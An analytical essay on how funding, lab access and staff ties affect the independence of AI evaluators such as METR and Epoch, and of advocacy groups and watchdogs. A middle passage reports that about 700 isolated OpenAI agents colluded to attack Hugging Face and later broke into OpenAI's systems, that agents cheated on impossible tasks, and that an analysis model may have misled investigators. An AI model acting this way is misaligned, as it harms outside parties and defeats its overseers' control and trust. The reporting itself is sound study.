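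METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, is a good organization to ask these questions about. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and published an unusual amount about the terms it works under.

### Who pays METR

METR gets almost all of its income from donations and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, the UK's AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview, and SFF. It does not name Coefficient Giving, though its list ends with "many others". METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest.

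The list gives names without amounts, so it can't show how concentrated METR's income is. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a funding initiative housed at TED raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organization RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, which is more than SFF expects to give to all its grantees this year. A few very large gifts probably account for much of the $71 million, and a donor would have to ask METR who gave them.

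Two of METR's funders, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, both distribute money from people who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Packard and Pew are old foundations outside the usual circle of AI safety funders, so their money probably does more for METR's independence than another grant from inside that circle.

METR's rule on gifts from lab employees has become much stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it would accept gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this as one of its conflicting incentives. The limit was much higher than the auditors' 15%, although it covered gifts from many people at several labs.

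In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said that its limits were generally tighter in practice, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations made or directed by frontier-lab employees.

The words about direction extend the rule to an employee who gives through a donor-advised fund. They don't clearly cover a former employee who still owns shares, or an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets its managers choose the grantees. If a pooled fund supplies 30% of an evaluator's income and Anthropic staff gave half of the fund's money, they are providing 15% of the evaluator's income without anyone breaking the rule. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing lab employees' money, but METR would need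 to ask its other intermediaries whether they accept it.

By refusing donations from lab staff, METR gives up money it could use. In its earlier post, METR said that hiring was its main constraint, that it competed with labs for researchers, and that fundraising limited its recruiting as lab pay rose sharply. It is refusing these donations just as Anthropic's employees are becoming able to give away a great deal of money, so the refusal is better evidence of its intentions than a conflict-of-interest statement would be.

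### Who supplies the models and computing

METR takes no payment from labs but accepts free use of their models, including what it calls "significant free tokens" (companies measure model use in tokens). METR used about $400,000 of free credits during six days at OpenAI's offices for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

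The credits are a fairly minor worry. METR could have paid for them with less than 1% of the $71 million it had just raised, and a donor who dislikes the arrangement could offer to pay instead. But METR also needed more than a thousand internal transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, which no donor can buy.

OpenAI's model also did much of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts, some of which came from agents running on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and said it could not rule out that Sol had misled it. METR could not question the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI was generous in other ways, and eventually raised METR's usage limit tenfold. But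 the company under investigation still supplied the evidence and the main tool for reading it, and controlled how fast that tool could run.

### Who can edit or block a report

AI companies can also limit what METR publishes. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. The terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report that did not need their approval.

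The OpenAI investigation that summer had somewhat different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing non-public information | Each company could, about itself | OpenAI could, except for the general scope and terms of the work |
| Questions | One risk assessment across four companies | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI |
| Comments on the draft | A week's notice, after which METR made minor edits | METR made corrections and edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
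| Telling readers about redactions | Only when METR thought them highly relevant | Where the two sides could agree on wording, plus a general statement |

Companies in the Frontier Risk Report could also withdraw without explanation at any time before approving the use of their information. All four stayed, but if a company is missing from a future edition, readers won't know whether it refused to take part or withdrew after seeing an unflattering draft.

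METR acknowledged that relying on good relationships with companies affected its judgment. It said this was why it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also said it tried not to invite comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right about the silent exit and the redactions, but it is less fair about the omitted claims, since a careful author with no relationships to protect might have cut them too.

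The OpenAI investigation was a harder test, because the company had just suffered a very public failure. METR's report was critical. It described about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, and reported that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. METR stood by its conclusions, but it explained at length how its evidence might be incomplete or wrong. It also admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report.

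The agreed scope probably protected OpenAI more than any edit did. It excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also excluded whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI added the question of whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehavior. The question was reasonable, and METR found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, but it was also the question whose answer was most likely to make the model look less culpable.

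One commenter discussing the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgments are defensible, because METR learned a great deal that nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have known, but OpenAI decided which subjects METR could learn about.

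METR did not say in either report that a funder had influenced its choices. The pressure it described came from its need to stay on good terms with labs. Funders may still have influence, but METR's openness about that pressure makes its silence about funders mildly reassuring.

### Where the staff come from and go next

A job offer from a lab could matter more to a researcher than anything a funder does. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. She also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation ended. That leaves open whether he and the foundation were already discussing the appointment during the investigation.

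*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet accountants' standards.

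AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at labs are well suited to evaluating models. An evaluator with no former lab staff would indeed miss things, but some ties should worry a donor more than others. If a METR employee used to work at Anthropic, they may still feel loyal to it, and the donor can ask whether they still own shares. An employee who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to go easy on it, and no record will show this until they leave. An evaluator could help by publishing how many of its departing staff went to labs, and which labs they joined.

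### What the evaluator discloses

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its assessments of companies, to disclose any that remain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's policy. METR records the full details of any possible conflict among the staff doing a risk assessment, and how they contributed. It then asks whether publishing those details would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment".

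The test is close to GAO's standard for independence in appearance, and it usefully makes someone write the conflict down. Its weakness is that METR itself has to imagine what an outsider would think. METR's staff know their colleagues are honest, so they may consider a tie harmless when a stranger would not.

Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field of AI testing lacks independence. He maps how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust the arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, a Georgetown University research center with effective altruism funding, and Longview.

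METR's test covers the staff working on one assessment, but he applies it to the evaluator's entire setting. The map also treats every link alike, though a grant from a foundation whose backers once invested in Anthropic is a weaker tie than a salary from Anthropic. He says little about how much money passes along each link. But he is right that the public will judge the whole arrangement, and that explaining each tie separately won't necessarily satisfy people.

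The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has come closest to publishing a shared standard. In an open letter on evaluators who work inside labs, the forum said that companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". A donor can't do much with that phrase unless the evaluator also sets limits that somebody could check, such as METR's ban on gifts from lab employees.

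Confidentiality rules also restrict disclosure. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs, and to avoid sweeping statements about labs except in official communications. Staff may say that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. METR could hardly get access without such rules, but they mean that an employee who sees something alarming can't simply tell the public. The rules also set levels of secrecy for information about funding and relationships with labs, so a prospective donor may have to press for it.

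### Epoch AI's different choices

Epoch AI's *Funders* describes nearly the opposite policy. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of Google DeepMind and xAI models. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidize its partners. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

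Epoch also publishes the amounts of its larger donations, which METR's list does not include, so the concentration of its donations can be calculated. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed donations since 2022, or 96%. Tallinn and SFF come next with about $1.2 million between them. The effective number of funders is 1.1. These figures combine several years and leave out small donors, contract income and a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, but no plausible correction would make Epoch's donations look diverse. Replacing just Coefficient's October 2026 grant of $22.7 million would take more than a third of what SFF expects to give this year.

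Epoch doesn't disclose the amounts of its contracts, so an outsider can't tell whether any lab supplies more than 15% of its income. It also invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money if its work became more important. This may be a sensible hedge for a research group, but it is awkward for one that publishes evaluations, because bad news about AI could reduce the value of its savings.

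The late disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath shows why a donor should read contracts as well as policies. Asking Epoch's question about editorial independence might not have revealed the problem, because the question concerns what Epoch publishes about its results, while the contract restricted what Epoch could say about who was paying. Epoch now addresses this gap by committing to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. It has continued to work with OpenAI on FrontierMath and lists a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data.

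A donor with no ties to a lab would probably do more for independence by giving to Epoch than to METR, since Epoch has one dominant funder and labs among its clients. Another lab contract would also diversify Epoch's income, but Epoch would then have one more customer whose models it tests.

### Anthropic's conditions for its reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, so who funds an evaluator matters in practice. Transformer cited METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as examples of suitable nonprofits.

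Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For one review, Anthropic showed METR five passages omitted from the public version of the report and a supplement with some of the underlying evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Readers thus had someone outside the company who could judge whether the omitted passages mattered.

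METR also helped invent the kind of policy under which it now reviews Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the basic idea. Auditors regard reviewing one's own earlier work as a threat to independence. METR did not write Anthropic's current policy, so the overlap is mild, but it is worth recording.

The requirement about financial interests could be weak. If it means only that a reviewer may not own Anthropic shares, a nonprofit could meet it while relying on donations from people who do. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to possible reviewers, which raises the same problem. Such a reviewer's income would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and a damaging review might make its donors poorer.

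METR's current rule bars direct gifts of this kind. A donor considering AVERI or another potential reviewer should ask whether it has a similar rule, whether the rule covers former employees and pooled funds, and what share of its income already comes from people with Anthropic equity. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. They are mainly research groups and may never have needed one, but any that started reviewing labs would need one.

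### When access depends on the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

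OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Donors could not have made OpenAI offer more access.

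Evaluators will probably need labs' cooperation even more in future. Apollo Research (2026) warns that, without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims that a model won't escape human control. Apollo would benefit from such access, but METR's experience supports the point. Of the 14 updates METR listed between January and early November 2026, eight were reviews or tests of a particular company's models, systems or risk reports, six concerning Anthropic and two OpenAI. An evaluator's board could usefully keep a table of access by company alongside its table of income by funder.

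The earlier model of self-censorship shows why more funders don't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator has twenty funders, none of whom would object to a damaging report about a lab. Publishing the report is worth $300,000 to the evaluator, as before, but keeping its access to the lab is worth $4 million. If publishing carries a 10% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is $400,000, so the evaluator stays silent. It might replace half of a lost grant by asking other funders, but only the lab can provide access to its unreleased models.

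Working with several labs helps an evaluator stay independent only if the labs react differently to a critical report. One lab might welcome a report that exposes a rival's mistakes. But METR said it worried that a harsh report on one company would make developers in general less willing to invite outsiders in. That would put all of METR's access at risk, just as a report that offends all of an organization's funders would put all of its funding at risk.

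Independent funding can still help an evaluator refuse bad terms, such as a lab's right to approve its report, because the evaluator can keep its staff employed while it looks for other work. It can also pay for studies that don't need a lab's permission. For example, METR didn't need any unreleased models for its randomized trial, which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools improved their productivity.

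## Checking the independence of watchdogs, journalists and advocacy groups

Watchdogs and advocacy groups can do most of their work without seeing a lab's unreleased models, so labs have less power over them than over evaluators. But they depend more on being trusted than evaluators do. Researchers who doubt a test of an AI model can sometimes repeat it, whereas a lawmaker with a few minutes to spend on an AI bill can't check an advocacy group's forecast of the bill's effects and may judge it by who paid for it. Opponents know this and may attack the funder, which is often easier than rebutting the argument.

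Journalists have traced Open Philanthropy's money to the salaries of fellows who work on AI in Congress and federal departments. Lawmakers can learn from this reporting who funds a fellow, but not whether the fellow's advice is good.

### Why policy money is not interchangeable

Coefficient Giving argues that money is "less fungible" in policy work than in delivering services, because the source of a group's funding affects its influence. A malaria charity can buy the same bed nets with anyone's money, but a conservative group that takes money from Good Ventures may lose the trust of Republican offices.

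Suppose such a group raises $2 million from conservative donors and then accepts $1 million from Good Ventures. If taking the new money makes the group's work 40% less persuasive, its $3 million has only as much influence as $1.8 million would have bought before, so the group would have done better to refuse. Good Ventures can't fix this by giving more, so it needs other donors to fund this kind of work.

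For the same reason, Coefficient mostly advises donors in this field on their own giving rather than pooling their money. A conservative who gave through a Coefficient fund would lose much of the advantage of being a recognizably conservative donor.

The argument is plausible, but Coefficient offers no measurements to support it. Bertrand and colleagues' study is some evidence against it, because comments from a company's grantees seemed to help the company with federal agencies. Perhaps officials often don't notice who funds whom. But most federal rules get little public attention, and in a public fight over AI laws, opponents will make sure lawmakers know about the funding.

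### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, launched Public First Action in late 2025 to campaign for AI safeguards and counter Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

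In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it hoped the group would promote but mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money. Reporters assumed the money would help elect candidates, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) shows. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a candidate who favored AI safety rules.

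Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The gift could pay for policy work and public education, but not for ads that told people how to vote. The distinction can be unclear. For example, Public First Action ran an ad that praised a New Jersey congressman and asked voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", which does not necessarily count as election spending under tax rules.

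Transformer thought the restriction left the group at a severe disadvantage against its opponents. That may be too pessimistic, because a restricted gift can still free up other money. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby and do some campaigning. People usually interpret the tax rules as requiring such a group to spend less than half its money on elections. If it spent $60 million from other donors, it could put just under $30 million into elections. Spending another $20 million from Anthropic on education would raise that limit by $10 million, to just under $40 million, and the other donors could supply all of the election money. The real limit may be lower, and Public First Action did not tell Transformer how much of its money it could spend on elections.

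People at Anthropic also gave their own money to the election effort. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article citing Bloomberg, reports that Dario Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC. Amodei's share was $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Voters could easily mistake the chief executive's money for the company's.

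In July the company gave Public First Action another $20 million. This time, Anthropic (2026) stated openly that neither gift could influence any federal, state or local election. Two months later, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) still counted Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that had together given over $180 million to political groups to elect candidates they liked.

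Public First Action already had a fairly wide funding base by then. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. Anthropic's share was therefore less than 25%, and its second gift could not have raised that above 40%. People still associated the group with Anthropic, probably because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors and Anthropic was the large donor they knew about. Naming the other donors might have helped more than finding new ones, provided the group's ties to them were less awkward.

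The association also helped the group. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made it look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, probably attracted like-minded donors and gave politicians some cover to support stronger rules. Public First Action's organizers credited their fundraising to a backlash against the other side's spending. If Transformer is right, some of the $60 million from other donors might not have come without Anthropic's $20 million, and refusing the gift on principle might have left the group smaller and its funding less diverse.

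Whether Anthropic's money limits what Public First Action says is harder to judge. In its July announcement, Anthropic calls for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block their release. An ordinary industry front group would not ask for that much. But Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, and it doesn't ask for a halt to training. The most useful test would be a bill that Public First Action's staff liked and Anthropic opposed. The other donors' $60 million would make it much easier for the group to support such a bill, but no public example has settled the question.

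Public First Action also tries to suit its message to different audiences, with one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that its committees have supported candidates including a Republican senator from Nebraska and a Democratic House candidate in Ohio. In July the group announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). This only partly follows Coefficient's recommendation. A Republican office would hear from a conservative messenger, but the money might still come from the donors who fund the Democratic work, and an opponent would be sure to point that out.

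Anthropic's name may also be worth less now than it was in February. Sledge reports that public anger over data centers and jobs grew during the year, and that the AI super PACs largely stayed out of the closest general election races. Some of the company's old allies have turned against it too. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If a funder's name becomes a liability, a group with other donors can give up that funder, but a group that gets 80% of its income from the funder has to keep defending it.

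### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, an advocacy group that had worked on SB 53, a California bill to make large AI companies more transparent and protect whistleblowers. In August Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one subpoena addressed to the group and another to himself, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025).

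According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted to know about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Musk, and asked for private communications about the bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, said it received a nearly identical demand.

Musk owned a competing AI company, so a judge might reasonably want to know if he was paying for the criticism. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine and said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. In another article, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, complained that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them.

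Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, denied taking Musk's money. *OpenAI #15*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints Calvin's statement, in which he concedes that OpenAI might have had a good-faith case if it had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. Calvin objected to the demand for his own messages about the bill. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI about his funding if it had asked.

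Futurism reports that, according to Johnston, insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of the subpoenas, despite the denials. His funders had given him enough independence to criticize OpenAI, but that didn't prevent this harm.

A wider funding base probably wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's subpoenas. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) lists the San Francisco Foundation among the recipients, and a community foundation has many donors. More funders would have given OpenAI's lawyers more names to ask about, and some donors might stop giving rather than appear in a court case. But money from several sources would help a group pay its legal bills if one donor left. Publishing a list of its funders before anyone demands it would make it harder to accuse the group of evading questions about its funding.

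It matters which funders are on that list. Calvin could answer the question about Musk with a flat no. A watchdog that got most of its money from Coefficient and mostly criticized OpenAI would have a harder time if asked about Anthropic, because it would have to explain the Anthropic shares that its main funder's backers moved into an unnamed nonprofit. That arrangement could be innocent and still sound terrible in a hearing. A donor with no stake in any lab would help most here, because the watchdog could give a short answer.

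### Outlets and researchers that refuse lab money

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, already refuses corporate money from companies that build frontier AI and does not "currently" accept personal donations from their employees, according to the policy that Transformer quotes. It does accept philanthropic money, which for Transformer comes mainly from Coefficient. Like METR, it gives up donations from Anthropic's newly rich staff, but Transformer's reporters can write about a lab without wondering whether its engineers will renew their donations.

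Transformer's published work is better evidence of its independence than its policy is. It revealed the restriction on Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which embarrassed both the company and a pro-safety group. Its article on Anthropic employees' giving warned of groupthink among the nonprofits that might receive the money. It also published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, Transformer's primary funder.

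A timid outlet would have left these things out. Still, readers can't see the stories that editors dropped. The same article was also fairly gentle with Coefficient, praising it for acknowledging its outsized influence. More funders would not obviously have changed either story. An investigation of Coefficient's own grants would be a much harder test, and a second large funder could matter there.

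New funders would also give Transformer's critics less to attack if the money came from outside AI. Transformer quotes an EA Forum commenter who warned that opponents could portray groups funded by AI insiders as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Tarbell's policy blocks the simplest version of that attack, but an opponent can still trace Transformer's money to Coefficient, then to Moskovitz and Tuna, and then to Anthropic shares. Funding from a press foundation or paying readers would break that chain, while another AI safety grantmaker might add a second one.

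Conflicts of interest are also harder to track when a small field has several funders. Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors discusses Longview, but it didn't initially disclose that Longview had given money to Tarbell. Transformer added the disclosure later. The omission was minor, but opponents keep track of mistakes like this.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of large technology companies, refuses corporate money. It can therefore criticize any company without criticizing a donor, but it gives up gifts like the one that helped Public First Action grow so quickly. The ban doesn't by itself cover an employee's personal gift or a grant from a foundation that owns technology stock, and a group could obey it while getting 90% of its income from one billionaire. Donors therefore have reason to ask AI Now what they would ask any other group, including how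 much of its income comes from each funder and whether those funders' money has a common source. The ban deprives critics of one easy line of attack, but AI Now would need a wider base of funders to protect it from the loss of a large foundation.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had a more basic problem in that too few people would fund its work. It lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, including a licensing system for the most advanced models. CAIP closed in 2025, after its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days.

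SFF and others had earlier given CAIP enough money to operate for about two years and hold more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. The group could say bluntly that AI might cause a catastrophe, a point many Washington groups prefer to soften. Green-Lowe blamed its closure on a handful of grantmakers with similar backgrounds. He estimated that US work on AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the main funders' AI safety teams had about four people with academic backgrounds for every one with political experience. He thought the funders favored research because they understood it, and that they had no written scoring system that might have corrected this bias.

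Green-Lowe's account of a selection effect is plausible, but he had just lost his funding. Open Philanthropy told him that it respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. Longview said it had more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. A former colleague who shared many of Green-Lowe's complaints also thought that CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. Two founding team members left early.

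CAIP had several possible funders, but none would keep it going. Each may have correctly judged it weak, or they may have shared a prejudice against advocacy. Either way, more funders with the same tastes would not have saved it. A funder with real political experience might have saved it, or might have turned it down with a better explanation.

The tax rules made the problem worse. US donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) such as CAIP, and foundations and donor-advised funds often can't make them. Open Philanthropy gave the scarcity of money available to such groups as a reason for its especially high bar. A group like this can have several friendly foundations among its contacts and none that can pay for its lobbying, so it mostly needs individuals who will give without a tax deduction.

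Within about a year of CAIP's closure, Public First Action, a nonprofit of the same type, had raised about forty times the roughly $2 million that CAIP had cost its funders. CAIP might have survived if it had reached Public First Action's donors in time, but they might not have funded it, because its licensing plan went well beyond the policies on Anthropic's February list. A wider donor base would have made CAIP's survival more likely, but only if some of the new donors wanted a group that demanded more than the labs did.

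### Whether more donors mean more targets

Some people doubt that diversification helps at all against political attacks, because critics will go after any funder. If so, each new donor gives them another target. Critics also pick out a group's most embarrassing donor rather than considering its donors as a whole.

A simple calculation shows what a group gains and loses. Suppose all donors give the same amount, each independently has a 10% chance of embarrassing the group in a given year, and the group drops any donor who does.

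| Number of donors | Chance of at least one embarrassment | Income lost for each donor dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 5% |

In every row, the group loses an average of 10% of its income a year. With one donor, trouble is rare but would probably force the group to close. With twenty, the group will have trouble in most years but can return the money and carry on. For a board that mainly fears closing, the last row is clearly the best.

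Having many donors looks worse for a board that mainly fears bad headlines. Reporters called Public First Action's committee "backed by Anthropic" although Anthropic's money could not legally pay for its election work. If each donor draws one bad headline every ten years on average, a group with twenty donors can expect two a year. That group is worse off than a group with one donor if a headline about a 5% donor does as much harm as one about an 80% donor.

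Critics are much more likely to attack a watchdog or advocacy group for taking money from a lab's chief executive than for taking $100 each from five hundred people. Who the new donors are therefore matters more than how many there are. Two donors whom the group's audience trusts could help it more than ten from the same circle as its main funder.

A donor can also help a group with one audience and hurt it with another. A prominent conservative donor might make an AI safety group more welcome in Republican offices but less welcome in Democratic ones. That donor may do better to fund a separate conservative group than a bipartisan one. The two groups could still share research, and neither would have to defend the other's funders.

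## Putting a number on the extra value of a diversifying gift

Donors choosing between grants need at least a rough estimate of how much more a gift is worth when it widens an organization's funding base. The estimate adds three possible benefits: the gift may make the organization freer to speak, help it survive if its main funder leaves, and release extra money from a main funder that limits its own share. It then subtracts what the organization spends to win and keep the new donor. Only the gain in freedom to speak is the independence premium, but the other parts belong in the total because they also affect whether the gift is a good idea.

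### An illustrative case

A hypothetical organization has an annual budget of $5 million and gets 80% of it from one funder. If a new donor gives $250,000 and the main funder cuts its grant by the same amount, the budget stays at $5 million and the main funder's share falls to 75%.

Suppose that when the main funder supplies 80% of the money, self-censorship destroys 30% of the value the organization could create by being candid, and that at 50% it destroys only 10%. If the loss shrinks steadily in between, a fall of five points in the funder's share recovers 3.3 points. Suppose also that the organization's work is worth what it costs and that a fifth of this value depends on candor. Then:

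speech gain = $5,000,000 × 20% × 3.3% = about $33,000

That is an independence premium of 13%.

For survival, suppose there is a 5% chance that the main funder leaves this year, and that the new donor raises the organization's chance of surviving the loss by three points, say from 40% to 43%:

survival gain = $5,000,000 × 5% × 3% = $7,500

This adds 3%, for a total of 16%. If winning the donor over and reporting to them take $12,500 of staff time, the total drops to 11%. This example has no share cap, so the gift releases no extra money.

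The speech and survival gains may overlap. GiveWell (2013) said it limited its reliance on Good Ventures because losing a dominant funder would force it to downsize, and this threat would make it very hard to stay independent. If an organization keeps quiet mainly because it fears having to close, better odds of survival are part of why it speaks more freely, and adding the two gains counts some of the benefit twice. The error is small because the survival gain is only 3%.

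### Which assumption decides the answer

The size of the budget and the size of the gift cancel out of the speech calculation, which leaves:

independence premium = share of value that depends on candor × (fall in self-censorship / fall in main funder's share)

In the example this is 20% × (20 / 30), or 13%. The percentage would be the same for a $25,000 gift to a $500,000 group. It would also be the same for a gift to an organization that does twice as much good per dollar, because the ordinary value of the gift doubles too.

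The table changes one input at a time and shows the total for speech and survival, before costs. The starting total is 16%.

| Input | Low | Used above | High | Total at low | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value that depends on candor | 5% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 36% |
| Fall in self-censorship as the funder's share goes from 80% to 50% | 0 points | 20 points | 30 points | 3% | 23% |
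| Chance that the main funder leaves this year | 1% | 5% | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| Rise in the chance of surviving that | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points | 14% | 19% |
| Work lost if the organization closes | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 15% | 22% |

The share of value that depends on candor affects the result most. At 50%, the independence premium alone is 33%. This is also the input a donor can best judge, by listing what the organization produced in the past year and estimating how much of it would have been useless if the organization had softened it. The share might be 5% for a program that trains researchers, which gives a premium of about 3%, and 80% for a watchdog, which gives a premium of 53%.

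The fall in self-censorship is the weakest input, because nobody appears to have measured it among AI safety grantees. It could be zero, and then there would be no premium, however much the organization's work depends on candor. It also includes only caution caused by the main funder. An evaluator might score 50% for candor, but if half of its self-censorship comes from fear of losing access to a lab's models, a new donor can't reduce that half, and the premium is 17% rather than 33%. If the new donor would object to the same reports as the main funder, the gift does little or nothing to reduce self-censorship.

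The steady decline is also a simplification. Six gifts of $250,000 bring the main funder's share from 80% to 50% and recover candor worth $200,000, or about $33,000 per gift. But the organization might not change at all until the fifth gift and then become much bolder. For a donor who gives alone and expects nobody to follow, 13% is therefore an average over many cases in which the gift has no effect on candor and a few in which it has a large one. The figure is more reliable for a donor who can bring in five others.

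### What the main funder does with the money it saves

In the example, the gift leaves the organization no richer because the main funder took back $250,000. The gift's ordinary value therefore depends on what the main funder does with that money. If it promptly makes another equally good grant, the new donor has in effect paid for that grant and also made the first organization a little more independent. The gift is then worth 1.16 times its face value, before costs.

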